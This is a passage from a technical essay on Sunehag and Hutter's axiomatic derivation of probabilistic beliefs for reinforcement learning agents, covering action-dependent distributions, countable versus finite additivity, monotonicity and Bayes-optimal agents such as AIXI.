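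Now suppose that A has won, and the bookmaker offers a reward of 1 if C wins the second race and a loss of 3 if D does. Sunehag and Hutter extend this offer to a bet on both races that pays 0 if B wins the first, as though the bookmaker had called it off. The expected reward is 1 × 0.3 − 3 × 0.1 = 0. Dividing both probabilities by 0.4 leaves the decision unchanged and makes them sum to 1, which gives 0.75 for C and 0.25 for D. So the conditional probability is

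Pr(C | A) = Pr(A and C) / Pr(A) = 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75.

Bayes' rule follows because the agent could have learned the result of the second race first. The probability of A and C together is Pr(A) · Pr(C | A) = 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3, and it is also Pr(C) · Pr(A | C) = 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Setting the two products equal gives one form of the rule.

This division is impossible if A's victory had probability zero. Every bet that depends on A winning then has an expected reward of zero, so the 2011 axioms hardly constrain whether the agent accepts it. An older theory, developed by Peter Williams in the 1970s and extended by Peter Walley, avoids the problem with nearly the same axioms. It also forbids the agent to accept a bet that can lose but never gain. *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (Zaffalon and Miranda, 2015) explains that such an acceptance set stays consistent after any event,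 even one with probability zero. Such events are common with continuous quantities. If two quantities follow a joint normal distribution, each exact value of the first has probability zero, yet someone who learns that value can still have sensible beliefs about the second.

The agent can assess a called-off bet before the first race, but the axioms do not imply that it will assess the second race in the same way once A has won. The 2011 paper on reinforcement learning defines learning as conditioning. In the companion paper, Sunehag and Hutter derive conditioning from a separate principle of time consistency, without which the agent could later change its mind about the beliefs it started with. Some philosophers have tried to justify conditioning by arguing that an agent who updates in any other way can be led into a sure loss by bets placed at different times, but Gallow argues that these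 arguments are invalid.

### Compared with Savage and Cox

*On rereading Savage* (2021) describes Savage's theory as a union of two earlier ones. Sunehag and Hutter return to one of these, the betting approach of Ramsey and de Finetti. Because the rewards are given, they only need to derive the beliefs, so four short axioms are enough.

The drawback is that the agent must value rewards linearly, as in the older betting arguments. If it accepts (7, −3), the adding axiom requires it to accept a million times as much, (7,000,000, −3,000,000). *Anticomonotonicity for Preference Axioms* (2023) describes adding as natural in finance but "highly restrictive" for individual choice, although it accepts linear values as reasonable for moderate stakes. The assumption suits a reinforcement learning agent better, because such an agent by definition maximises the expected total of its rewards, though these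 totals may not be able to express every goal.

Without linear values, an agent may have no probabilities in the usual sense, even if it has an opinion on every bet. In an example from *Nonlinear desirability theory* (2022), an agent's buying and selling price for the bet (−2, 1) is 0, but its price for the same bet at half the stakes, (−1, 0.5), is −0.5. These prices can't be expected values, because halving every reward also halves the expected value, which would still be 0.

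The adding axiom can be weaker than Sunehag and Hutter's version. *Anticomonotonicity for Preference Axioms* proves that, if every bet has an exact cash equivalent and the agent ranks bets consistently, the axiom only has to hold for bets that hedge each other, where one pays more when the other pays less, such as (2, −3) and (−3, 2). Someone who wants to reject the axiom can therefore look for a counterexample among hedges.

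In 1946, the American physicist Richard Cox argued for probabilities without using bets. Cox assumed that a degree of belief is a number, that the belief in a statement determines the belief in its negation, and that the belief in "V and W" depends only on the belief in V and the belief in W given V. From these and some assumptions about smoothness, Cox concluded that degrees of belief must be probabilities, perhaps on a different scale.

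Halpern's *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (1999) refutes this conclusion for finite sets of possibilities. Cox's proof needs the rule for combining beliefs to be associative, meaning that when a reasoner combines three beliefs, it doesn't matter which two are combined first. In a finite set, Cox's basic assumptions guarantee this only for the combinations that occur. Halpern constructed an example with 12 possibilities in which associativity would make two results equal, but one is 3/19 and the other is very slightly less.

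Jeff Paris had already given a correct proof, but it required beliefs so finely graded that there must be infinitely many possibilities. Terenin and Draper (2015) point out in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* that this excludes even a pair of dice. They instead assume that the rules of reasoning still work if the same event can happen again, which covers dice.

Sunehag and Hutter's theorem needs no such repair and applies to a single coin toss. Paris needed infinite variety among events, but here the bets provide it, because their stakes can be any real numbers. This only helps if the agent has an opinion on every bet.

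Cox's theory makes a similar assumption, because if beliefs are real numbers, any two of them are comparable, as Halpern notes in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*. *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (Van Horn, 2017) derives probabilities without this assumption, by requiring an extended logic to preserve four properties of ordinary logic. The probability of a statement is then the proportion of cases in which it is true, out of all the cases the premises allow. If the only premise is that exactly one of two levers is good, each lever has a probability of 1/2 of being good. A reasoner would need further premises to reach the 0.6 in the lever example, whereas the 2011 axioms allow any probability from 0 to 1.

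### Must an agent have an opinion on every bet?

Completeness makes the agent's probabilities unique. Suppose there are three outcomes and the agent's only firm opinion is that a ticket paying 1 in outcome 1 is worth exactly 0.5. The remaining probability of 0.5 can be divided between outcomes 2 and 3 in any way, so the agent could adopt any price from 0 to 0.5 for a ticket on outcome 2 without contradicting itself. De Finetti proved that an agent with consistent prices can always extend them to further bets without contradiction, and *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025) generalises this result to agents that can only rank some bets above others.

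Sunehag and Hutter concede that an agent with a single task may not need so many opinions. In their example, someone choosing between two pizza companies with equally good pizzas at the same price only needs to believe that one is more likely to deliver on time, without knowing how much more likely.

The lever example is similar. Only two policies are worth considering, starting with A and starting with B, each switching levers after a 0. Starting with A earns (2, 1) and starting with B earns (1, 2), where the first entry is the reward if A is the good lever and the second is the reward if B is. The difference is (1, −1), so the agent only needs to know which lever is more likely to be good. The exact probability matters if pulling A jams B. Starting with A then earns (2, 0), starting with B still earns (1, 2), and A is the better start only if its probability of being good is above 2/3.

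Sunehag and Hutter justify completeness on the grounds that their agent should be able to pursue any task. Each new set of rewards is a new bet, and with enough bets the qualitative belief "A is more likely" no longer settles every choice. This is a good reason for a general-purpose agent to have precise probabilities, but a weaker one for a cleaning robot, which will face only a small part of the possible bets.

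Sunehag and Hutter (2015) treat completeness as a description of the setting, because an agent must either accept an offer or not. Similarly, according to the encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory*, completeness holds automatically if a preference is just a disposition to choose, but people may well have no preference if it is a judgement about which option is better.

The difficulty remains even if we read completeness as a fact about behaviour. A cautious person who knows nothing about horses may refuse to bet either for or against A. This person has made a choice about every offer, but violates symmetry, which treats refusing one side of a bet as a willingness to take the other. Sunehag and Hutter later relaxed symmetry for a different reason, to let an agent explore.

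One can also try to defend completeness more directly, by showing that gaps in an agent's preferences can cost it money. Suppose an agent thinks that the probability of outcome 1 is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5, and prefers one option to another only if every probability in this range favours it. The expected reward of the bet (7, −3) is then between −1 and 2, so the agent has no preference between the bet and a sure reward of 1, or between the bet and a sure reward of 0. It might therefore exchange the 1 for the bet and then the bet for 0, which leaves it 1 worse off for certain.

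*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) traces the fullest version of this argument to Johan Gustafsson and describes a reply by Elliott Thornley, which Sami Petersen later made precise. The agent can avoid the loss by never accepting something worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the sure 1, it would keep the bet and refuse the 0. This reply works, but the agent must remember earlier offers, so a single fixed acceptance set no longer describes its behaviour.

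Many decision theorists don't require an agent's preferences to be complete, only that their gaps can be filled without contradiction. For bets with linear rewards, *Information algebras of coherent sets of gambles in general possibility spaces* (2021) states that every acceptance set that is consistent in Williams's sense is the intersection of all the complete sets that contain it. Apart from bets on the boundary, each complete set corresponds to one probability distribution. An agent with gaps therefore acts on a set of distributions and accepts a bet only when it is favourable under all of them, as the agent with the range from 0.2 to 0.5 does.

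## The axioms of 2011 when the action changes the outcome

The four axioms assume that the agent can't affect the outcome it bets on. *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) considers a manager who bets on whether one of her employees will get a promotion, a decision she makes herself. Suppose one bet earns her 100 if the employee gets the promotion and costs her 120 otherwise, and a second bet reverses these payoffs. She would accept either bet, because she can make sure of winning it. The adding axiom then requires her to accept both together, which costs her 20 whatever she decides.

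No single probability of promotion explains the choices of a worker who can bet on her own promotion and also influence it. Baccelli shows that, if influencing the outcome has no downside for her, she values each bet by the most favourable of several probability distributions. An observer who sees her bets but not her other actions therefore can't tell her apart from an optimist. Sunehag and Hutter keep their axioms by having the agent choose an action together with a bet, and by treating each action as a separate environment with its own outcome.

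### One environment for each action

Suppose a robot can spend the next hour cleaning either the hall or the kitchen, and will either finish the room or get stuck. Cleaning the hall comes with a bet x, which pays xᵢ if outcome i follows. Cleaning the kitchen comes with a bet y, which pays yⱼ if outcome j follows. Sunehag and Hutter define preferring the hall with x to the kitchen with y as accepting the bet x − y on the pair of outcomes. If cleaning the hall would lead to i and cleaning the kitchen would lead to j, this bet pays xᵢ − yⱼ, the robot's gain from choosing the hall over the kitchen.

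With invented rewards of 4 for finishing the hall, −2 for getting stuck there, 5 for finishing the kitchen and −1 for getting stuck there, the bet is:

| | Would finish the kitchen | Would get stuck in the kitchen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would finish the hall | 4 − 5 = −1 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Would get stuck in the hall | −2 − 5 = −7 | −2 + 1 = −1 |

Sunehag and Hutter conclude that a rational agent uses a separate probability distribution for each action. There are non-negative numbers pᵢ and qⱼ such that the agent prefers action 1 with x if Σ pᵢxᵢ is greater than Σ qⱼyⱼ, and action 2 with y if it is smaller. They interpret p as the probabilities given action 1 and q as the probabilities given action 2. The agent therefore compares expected rewards, and the same event can be likely after one action and unlikely after the other.

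### The scale of the two distributions

The printed proof derives p and q separately. It applies the half-space theorem for passive bets to choices between action 1 with some bet and action 2 with the zero bet, which gives p. It then does the same with the actions exchanged, which gives q. Each set of choices determines its distribution only up to a positive factor, because multiplying every pᵢ by 2 doesn't change whether Σ pᵢxᵢ is above zero. One can scale p and q so that each sums to 1, but comparisons with the zero bet don't show that this scaling weighs them correctly against each other.

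For example, an agent could count everything it might earn from action 2 double. It would then prefer action 1 only if Σ pᵢxᵢ is greater than 2 × Σ qⱼyⱼ. In every choice that involves a zero bet, it would behave exactly like an agent that doesn't double. But it would choose a sure 1 from action 2 over a sure 1.5 from action 1.

The definition of preference can close this gap. The following derivation is not in Sunehag and Hutter's paper, although it uses only their definitions and their theorem. Treat x − y as a single bet on the joint outcome (i, j). By the half-space theorem, the agent has one probability rᵢⱼ for each pair, these probabilities sum to 1, and the agent accepts the bet if Σ rᵢⱼ(xᵢ − yⱼ) is positive. The sum splits into two parts:

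Σᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ(xᵢ − yⱼ) = Σᵢ pᵢxᵢ − Σⱼ qⱼyⱼ, where pᵢ = Σⱼ rᵢⱼ and qⱼ = Σᵢ rᵢⱼ.

So p and q are the marginals of the same joint distribution. Both sum to 1, so there is no factor left to choose. The agent that counts action 2 double now violates the axiom on sure losses, because it gives up a sure 1.5 for a sure 1 and loses 0.5 for every pair of outcomes.

The robot might have these joint probabilities:

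| | Would finish the kitchen | Would get stuck in the kitchen | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Would finish the hall | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Would get stuck in the hall | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

The bet x − y has an expected reward of −1 × 0.3 + 5 × 0.2 − 7 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.4 = −0.4, so the robot should clean the kitchen. The marginals lead to the same choice, because the expected reward is 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 1 for cleaning the hall and 5 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.6 = 1.4 for cleaning the kitchen.

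This repair assumes that a sure reward of 1 has the same value after either action. That is reasonable for an agent whose rewards are given, as long as they already account for the effort each action takes. Economists can't always assume it, because money may be worth more to a healthy person than to a sick one. Karni's *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* (2008) also derives probabilities that depend on the action, from preferences over plans that specify an action and a bet for each possible observation. As a common measure of value, Karni uses bets whose payoffs offset the direct effect of each outcome on the person's welfare. Under Karni's axioms, these bets can be identified from the person's choices, so there is no need to assume that a constant sum of money is equally valuable in every outcome.

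### Bets on outcomes that cannot both occur

In the joint table, the robot is more likely to finish the kitchen if it would also finish the hall. This correlation has no effect on its choice. Suppose that the probability in the top left cell is t instead of 0.3. To keep the same marginals, the other cells must be 0.5 − t, 0.4 − t and 0.1 + t, and t can be anything from 0 to 0.4. The expected reward of x − y is then

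−t + 5(0.5 − t) − 7(0.4 − t) − (0.1 + t) = −0.4,

whatever t is. The same happens with any other rewards. Raising t moves probability from one diagonal of the table to the other, but the payoffs on each diagonal add up to x₁ + x₂ − y₁ − y₂.

The full set of axioms still requires the robot to have a definite t, because it must have an opinion on every bet on the pair. One such bet pays 1 if the robot would finish exactly one of the rooms. Its expected reward is 0.9 − 2t, which can be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. Nobody can settle this bet, because the robot can't spend the same hour in both rooms. Repeating the experiment with a thousand similar robots doesn't help, because each shows what happens in only one room. The axioms therefore require beliefs that no evidence could correct. The version of Savage's table with richer states had the same drawback.

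This drawback is avoidable if the only aim is to derive p and q. Suppose the agent has opinions only on bets of the form xᵢ − yⱼ, each of which is a choice between actions that it could really face. Adding such bets, scaling them or reversing their signs produces more bets of the same form, so the half-space argument works on them alone. It gives a rule that compares Σ pᵢxᵢ with Σ qⱼyⱼ. Adding 1 to every payoff of both x and y leaves xᵢ − yⱼ unchanged, so it must also leave the difference between the two sums unchanged, which requires p and q to have the same total. The axiom on sure losses then requires only that the agent never pick an action whose best payoff is below the other action's worst.

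The statistician Philip Dawid also argues for assuming less in the study of cause and effect. Many statisticians give each patient one potential outcome for every possible treatment and assume a joint distribution over these outcomes. In *Potential outcomes and decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, Dawid (2024) calls the dependence between them "both unknowable and (fortunately!) irrelevant" and uses a separate distribution for each treatment. He accepts, however, that potential outcomes seem unavoidable for questions about what would have happened in a particular case if someone had acted differently.

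Some goals do depend on the correlation between the outcomes of different actions. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, discuss a judge who can release people before trial or require cash bail. Of those arrested, 5/6 would avoid rearrest if released and 6/7 would avoid it under bail. The judge considers it twice as bad to cause a rearrest by imposing bail as to miss a chance of preventing one. If the two outcomes are independent, bail causes a rearrest in 5/42 of cases and prevents one in 6/42. The judge gives the prevented cases half weight, so they count as 3/42, which is less than 5/42, and the judge prefers release. If bail never causes a rearrest, the same overall rates imply that it prevents rearrest in 1/42 of cases, and the judge should require it.

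Koch and colleagues show that such preferences can satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms if the lotteries are over all the potential outcomes, not just the one that happens. They also identify the extra axiom that makes correlation between potential outcomes irrelevant. It requires indifference between any two situations with the same decision and the same distribution for each potential outcome taken separately. With this axiom, utility must be a sum of terms that each depend on the decision and a single potential outcome. Unlike the robot's rewards, the judge's values don't have this form.

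Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, consider data in which, among people with the same recorded characteristics, every decision has some chance of being made and is independent of the potential outcomes, as in a randomised trial. They prove that such data determine the difference in expected loss between every pair of policies exactly when the loss has the same additive form, apart from a term that doesn't depend on the decision. An agent with opinions on every pair of outcomes could serve both the judge and the robot's owner, but for the judge it would rely partly on a number that the data can't determine.

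### From one choice to a whole policy

Sunehag and Hutter extend the theory to finitely many steps by treating a whole policy, or action tree, as a single action. Its outcome is the sequence of percepts up to the last step T. A bet can pay out at every step, and each payment can depend on all actions and percepts so far. The agent therefore has a distribution over percept sequences for each tree.

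For an agent that is already partway through, they condition on the history. Their proposition is that its preferences at step t maximise the expected total reward under the probabilities

Pr(eₜ, …, e_T | a₁e₁ … aₜ₋₁eₜ₋₁, aₜ, …, a_T).

These are beliefs about future percepts, given the past and the actions that the agent plans to take. Sunehag and Hutter's companion paper gives a formula for calculating them, which for two steps is

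Pr(e₂ | e₁, a₁, a₂) = Pr(e₁, e₂ | a₁, a₂) / Pr(e₁ | a₁).

This is the division from the two horse races, with the actions added as conditions.

The proposition's one-sentence proof takes some steps for granted. The earlier result concerns two actions, whereas even a short task has many policies. If the agent used a separate joint distribution for each comparison between two policies, its preferences could form a cycle. Suppose policy 1 offers a ticket that pays 1 for success, policy 2 a sure 0.6 and policy 3 a sure 0.7. An agent that puts the chance of success at 0.5 when it compares policy 1 with policy 2, but at 0.9 when it compares policy 1 with policy 3, prefers 2 to 1, 1 to 3, and 3 to 2. Requiring transitivity across all policies rules this out, because if the two estimates differed at all, two sure rewards between them could be chosen to create a cycle.

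The formula also assumes that the probability of e₁ doesn't depend on the second action, since its denominator is Pr(e₁ | a₁). But if each tree has its own distribution, the robot can assign a probability of 0.5 to finishing the hall if it will go to the kitchen afterwards, and 0.6 if it will stay in the hall, in which case no single number can go in the denominator.

One joint distribution over complete environments removes both problems. In the 2011 paper, an environment without chance is a tree that specifies a percept after every sequence of actions. With two actions and two percepts, there are 64 such environments for two steps and four for one step, which are the four cells of the robot's table. An agent that spreads its probability over the 64 environments uses the same distribution for a policy in every comparison. Its probability for the first percept also can't depend on the second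 action, because the first percept comes before that action in every environment. Like the joint table, this distribution goes beyond the printed proof and requires the agent to have opinions that can't be inferred from its choices.

Correlation between the results of different actions can matter over several steps. In the earlier lever example, exactly one lever was good, so a 0 from lever A meant that B would pay. The policy of pulling A and switching after a 0 was worth 1.6. Suppose instead that each lever is permanently good or bad, independently of the other, and that A is good with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. After a 0 from A, B now pays with probability only 0.4, and the same policy is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 1.36. The difference comes from the correlation between A's payment at the first step and B's at the second, and an agent can observe both in one history.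 What B would have paid at the first step still has no separate influence on any policy's value.

In Sunehag and Hutter's 2015 restatement, each history includes its rewards, so policies differ only in how probable they make each history. Here too, an agent's ranking of policies for a single task does not determine its probabilities, because many distributions would produce the same ranking.

### Cause or indication

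The theory derives a distribution for each action but doesn't relate these distributions to each other. According to *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (2013), this is common in decision theory, where the symbols for actions merely index different probability functions. The probabilities under action A and under action B don't determine what would happen if an agent did both at once. If a robot can vacuum, mop, or do both together, it needs a separate distribution for the combination, which the axioms don't restrict.

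The 2011 axioms also leave open why an outcome is probable given an action. Suppose the robot usually gets stuck when it chooses the kitchen. The kitchen rug might catch its wheels, or a worn sensor might make it both choose the kitchen and get stuck wherever it goes. In the second case, choosing the kitchen is a sign that the robot will get stuck but not the cause, so going to the hall instead wouldn't help. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, point out that a theory of this kind takes the distribution for each action as given, and that one can supply either the probabilities after observing the action or those after intervening to make it happen. The phrase "would finish" in the tables suggests an intervention, but both kinds of probability satisfy the axioms.

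## The axioms of 2011 with infinitely many environments

A universal agent has to consider infinitely many environments, because any program could be producing its percepts. Programs are finite strings, so one can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. A policy is then a bet with an infinite list of payoffs, where the nth payoff is the policy's expected total reward in environment n. In the lever example, each policy had only two payoffs because there were two environments.

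A bet with infinitely many possible outcomes may have no finite expected reward. If outcome i has probability 2^(−i) and the bet pays 2^i, every outcome adds 1 to the sum Σ pᵢxᵢ, so the sum is infinite. Sunehag and Hutter therefore restrict the bets on which the agent must have an opinion. The kind of belief that follows from the axioms depends on this restriction.

### Two spaces of bets

The space c₀ contains the bets whose payoffs tend to zero, such as (1, 1/2, 1/3, …). The larger space ℓ∞ ("l-infinity") contains all bets whose payoffs stay within fixed bounds, such as (1, 1, 1, …). In both spaces, two bets are close if their payoffs differ only slightly in every outcome. In their companion paper, Sunehag and Hutter used c₀, arguing that programs far down the list are harder to guess, so the rewards at stake there should shrink.

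The four axioms also apply to infinite lists. According to the theorem, an agent that satisfies them has a rule f that gives every bet a value, and the agent accepts a bet x if f(x) is positive and refuses it if f(x) is negative. The rule is linear, so the value of a sum of bets is the sum of their values. It is also continuous, so close bets have close values. Mathematicians call the set of all continuous linear rules on a space its dual space. The agent's rule also never gives a negative value to a bet that can't lose, and the possible belief systems are the rules in the dual space that meet this condition.

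In c₀, every such rule is an ordinary weighted sum. Let pᵢ be the value of a bet that pays 1 in outcome i and 0 otherwise. If we replace all payoffs of a bet x after outcome j with 0, the resulting bet is worth p₁x₁ + … + pⱼxⱼ. This changes no payoff by more than the largest absolute value among the later payoffs, which tends to 0 as j grows. By continuity, the values of these bets approach the value of x, so f(x) = Σ pᵢxᵢ. Continuity also makes the sum of the weights finite, so we can scale them to sum to 1.

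The argument fails in ℓ∞. If we cut off (1, 1, 1, …) after a million outcomes, the new bet still differs from the original by 1 in every later outcome. So the values of the tickets don't determine the value of the whole bet, and some belief systems on ℓ∞ are not weighted sums.

### Finite and countable additivity

The corollary to the theorem is that beliefs on c₀ are countably additive, while beliefs on ℓ∞ may be only finitely additive. Countable additivity means that the probability that one of infinitely many mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. Finite additivity guarantees this only for finitely many events.

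De Finetti's standard example is a lottery over all positive integers in which no number is favoured. Each number has probability 0, the even numbers together have probability 1/2, and the multiples of 7 have probability 1/7. Some number is certain to win, but the individual probabilities add up to 0. No countably additive probability can treat all the numbers alike, and de Finetti thought a theory of rational belief shouldn't rule out such a lottery.

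Savage also declined to require countable additivity. Liu (2020), in *Countable Additivity, Idealisation, and Conceptual Realism*, finds his reasons inconclusive. One reason was that Savage wanted every set of states to have a probability, which causes difficulties when the states are as numerous as the points on a line. These difficulties don't arise for a numbered list of environments, because any weights that sum to 1 give every set of environments a probability. The lottery is the reason that applies here, and Liu mentions the reply that any real process for picking a number would favour smaller numbers.

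Ernest Adams showed in 1962 that beliefs of this kind can lead to a sure loss. In Liu's version, the agent thinks it equally likely that a number comes from de Finetti's lottery or from a process that picks n with probability 2^(−n). The probability of n is then 2^(−n−1). For every n, somebody offers a bet that pays 2^(−n−1) for certain but costs, say, 0.8 if n comes up. Each bet has an expected value of 0.2 × 2^(−n−1), so the agent accepts it. The certain payments add up to 0.5, but exactly one number comes up and costs the agent 0.8, so the agent loses 0.3 whatever happens.

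Sunehag and Hutter's axioms permit this, because the adding axiom covers only finitely many bets at a time. A defender of de Finetti can reply that nobody could finish making infinitely many bets. The case against finite additivity is stronger for an agent that has to learn. If its prior gives each environment a probability of zero, as the lottery does, no evidence that it considered possible beforehand can raise any of these probabilities above zero.

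Sunehag and Hutter point out that a space even larger than ℓ∞ can also restore countable additivity, so a space as small as c₀ isn't required. For example, suppose the agent must also have an opinion on bets with growing payoffs, as long as xₙ/n tends to zero. Its beliefs must then be weighted sums again, but with Σ n · pₙ finite. Probabilities proportional to 2^(−n) satisfy this condition. Probabilities proportional to 1/n² don't, although they work for bounded bets.

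### A gap in the proof for c₀

The published proof works for ℓ∞ but needs an extra assumption for c₀. It separates the interior of the acceptance set Z from the interior of its mirror image −Z. A bet is in the interior of a set if all sufficiently close bets are also in the set. In ℓ∞, the interior of Z contains (1, 1, 1, …), because no bet whose payoffs are all within 1/2 of 1 can lose. In c₀, the set of bets that can't lose has an empty interior, because each bet's payoffs eventually fall below any positive number ε, and subtracting ε from one of these late payoffs makes it negative.

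An example that is not in the paper shows that the gap is real. Suppose an agent regards each outcome as infinitely more likely than the one before. Among bets with finitely many non-zero payoffs, it accepts the zero bet and those whose last non-zero payoff is positive. This rule satisfies the axioms, and with the axiom of choice one can extend it to all of c₀. The agent would give up any number of tickets on outcome 1 for a single ticket on outcome 2, so p₂ would have to be at least n times p₁ for every n, which forces p₁ to be 0. The same argument applies to every other outcome, and since probabilities must sum to 1, no probabilities describe this agent.

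One remedy is to require that the limit of any convergent sequence of acceptable bets is also acceptable. Z and −Z are then closed sets whose union is c₀, so at least one of them has nonempty interior by Baire's category theorem. The other does too by symmetry, and the rest of the proof still works.

### Banach limits and monotone decisions

Sunehag and Hutter give a Banach limit as an example of beliefs on ℓ∞ that are not a weighted sum. A Banach limit values every convergent bet at the limit of its payoffs, and the Hahn-Banach theorem guarantees that this rule can be extended to all bounded bets, including those whose payoffs do not converge. Payoffs in any finite number of environments have no effect on the value, so an agent with this rule assigns zero to a bet that loses a million in each of the first thousand environments and pays nothing in the rest.

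In the example, the agent accepts x whenever f(x) ≥ 0. This breaks the fourth axiom. The payoffs of (1, 1/2, 1/3, …) have the limit 0, so the agent accepts both this sequence and the other side, (−1, −1/2, −1/3, …), which loses in every outcome. *Countably Additive Subjective Probabilities* (Stinchcombe, 1997) describes the same problem in Savage's theory, where an agent can be indifferent between two acts even though one is better in every state.

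The example can be repaired by adding a tie-break, so that the agent accepts x if f(x) is positive, or if f(x) is zero and the ordinary weighted sum x₁/2 + x₂/4 + x₃/8 + … is at least zero. The agent then refuses (−1, −1/2, −1/3, …) and satisfies all four axioms, but it still ignores the first thousand environments whenever the far end of the list makes f(x) positive or negative.

To exclude such agents, Sunehag and Hutter add a condition they call monotonicity. For every sufficiently large j, the agent must make the same decision on a bet cut off after outcome j as on the full bet. The repaired agent violates this condition. It accepts (−2, 1, 1, 1, …), whose payoffs have the limit 1, but refuses every shortened version, because the shortened versions all have the limit 0 and weighted sums below −1 + 1/2 = −1/2.

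A monotone agent's decisions on ℓ∞ follow a weighted sum. Shortened bets are in c₀, where the value is a weighted sum, so an agent that accepted a bet with Σ pᵢxᵢ < 0 would refuse every shortened version that keeps enough of the list. Monotonicity forbids this. In effect, it requires that a long enough initial part of the list always determines the decision, but it sets no limit on how long that part may need to be.

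Taken literally, the condition is too strict when the expected reward is exactly zero. An agent with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … may be indifferent to (−1, 1, 1, …), whose expected reward is −1/2 + 1/2 = 0. But every shortened version has a slightly negative expected reward, so the agent refuses it. The condition should therefore apply only to bets that the agent definitely accepts or definitely refuses.

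The economist Kenneth Arrow had added a similar condition to Savage's theory around 1970, following work by Villegas in 1964. Mackenzie (2019), in *A foundation for probabilistic beliefs with or without atoms*, states it for events. If each event in a shrinking sequence is at least as likely as a fixed event A, then the event that they all happen must be at least as likely as A. De Finetti's lottery violates this. For every n, "the number is above n" is more likely than "the number is even", but no number is above every n.

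Villegas proved that a probability representing an agent's comparisons of events is countably additive exactly when this condition holds. Arrow considered it a "harmless simplification". The condition doesn't guarantee that such a probability exists. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg had found comparisons among events built from only five outcomes that look consistent but that no probability fits. Sunehag and Hutter avoid this difficulty by starting from bets, whose stakes carry more information than a ranking of events.

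*Simple axioms for countably additive subjective probability* (Kopylov, 2010) replaces two of Savage's axioms with a modified form of Arrow's. *Monotone continuous multiple priors* (Chateauneuf, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2005) shows that Arrow's condition also corresponds to countable additivity for an agent that has several distributions and judges each option by the least favourable one.

### The Bayes-optimal agent as a monotone agent

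To apply the theorem to policies, Sunehag and Hutter assume that rewards are never negative, that every policy earns a finite total, and that some policy earns a positive total in each environment. Write V*(ν) for the best value V(π, ν) that any policy π achieves in environment ν. If V*(ν) is never above 1, every policy is a bounded bet. A monotone agent then has weights w(ν) with a finite sum, and picks the policy that maximises

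Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν), summed over every environment ν.

This is the Bayes-optimal agent. The 2011 paper calls it AIXI, but AIXI in the narrower sense also requires the weights of the universal prior, which the axioms don't determine. An agent that puts all its weight on a single environment also satisfies the axioms. Sunehag and Hutter therefore define universality as a separate property. An agent is universal for a class of environments if, for every sequence of percepts that some environment in the class would produce, the probability it assigns to the sequence so far never falls below some positive constant. An agent that gives every environment in the class a positive weight is universal for that class.

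If the best values have no upper bound, some policies may be unbounded bets. Sunehag and Hutter then divide each payoff by the best value in its environment, so that every policy's payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Environments that offer very large rewards must now have small enough weights to keep Σ w(ν) · V*(ν) finite. Otherwise the agent would expect infinite reward and could not compare its options.

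### Expected reward and relative reward

The same division suggests another criterion. A policy's relative reward in an environment is V(π, ν)/V*(ν), the share of the best possible reward that it earns there. An agent could maximise the average of this share instead of the average reward. Suppose there are two environments with best values of 10 and 1 and weights of 0.1 and 0.9. One policy earns the maximum in the first environment and nothing in the second, and the other policy does the reverse:

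| Policy | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Expected reward, weights 0.1 and 0.9 | Relative reward, weights 0.1 and 0.9 | Relative reward, weights 0.53 and 0.47 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 |

With the same weights, the two criteria favour different policies. They favour the same one if the weights for relative reward are first multiplied by the best value in each environment. This gives 0.1 × 10 = 1 and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, or about 0.53 and 0.47 after scaling. An observer therefore can't tell from an agent's choices between policies at the start whether it maximises expected reward and gives environment 1 a probability of 0.1, or maximises relative reward and gives it a probability of about 0.53. Sunehag and Hutter note that expected reward can always be translated into relative reward if the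 best values have an upper bound, while the reverse needs a lower bound above zero.

The agreement usually ends once the agent starts to learn. Suppose both environments pay 0.9 at the first step whatever the agent does, so the best remaining values are 9.1 and 0.1. The percept is equally probable in both environments, so the ratio of the relative weights stays at 10 to 9. To match expected reward, the ratio would now have to be 0.1 × 9.1 to 0.9 × 0.1, or about 10 to 1.

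### When the agent learns to succeed

The 2011 paper ends with a theorem about an agent that maximises relative reward. Because the total reward is finite, the reward still to come shrinks to zero under every policy, so its size is a poor measure of how well an agent is doing. Sunehag and Hutter instead measure an agent's skill at time k, which is its remaining reward divided by the highest remaining reward possible, and is therefore at most 1.

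The theorem rests on the demanding premise that there are policies π₁, π₂, π₃, …, one for each starting time, whose skill approaches 1 in every environment that the history hasn't contradicted. Its conclusion is that, if the agent also gives every environment in the class a positive weight, the agent's own skill in the true environment μ approaches 1. For deterministic environments, the proof adapts Hutter's 2002 argument about shortfalls, with the shortfall now defined as 1 minus the skill. By the premise, the shortfall of πₖ tends to zero in each environment. Its weighted average does too, because finitely many environments carry nearly all the weight and no shortfall exceeds 1. The agent picks the plan with the highest average skill, so its own average shortfall is no larger. The history never contradicts μ, so the weight of μ never falls below its initial value p(μ), and the agent's shortfall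 in μ is at most 1/p(μ) times the average.

Environments that involve chance need an additional step, because bad luck can reduce the weight of the true environment μ. Hutter had supplied this step for discounted rewards. The history's probability under the mixture, divided by its probability under μ, never rises on average when μ is true. A theorem about such processes implies that this ratio converges to a finite value with probability 1, so the weight of μ stays above some positive number.

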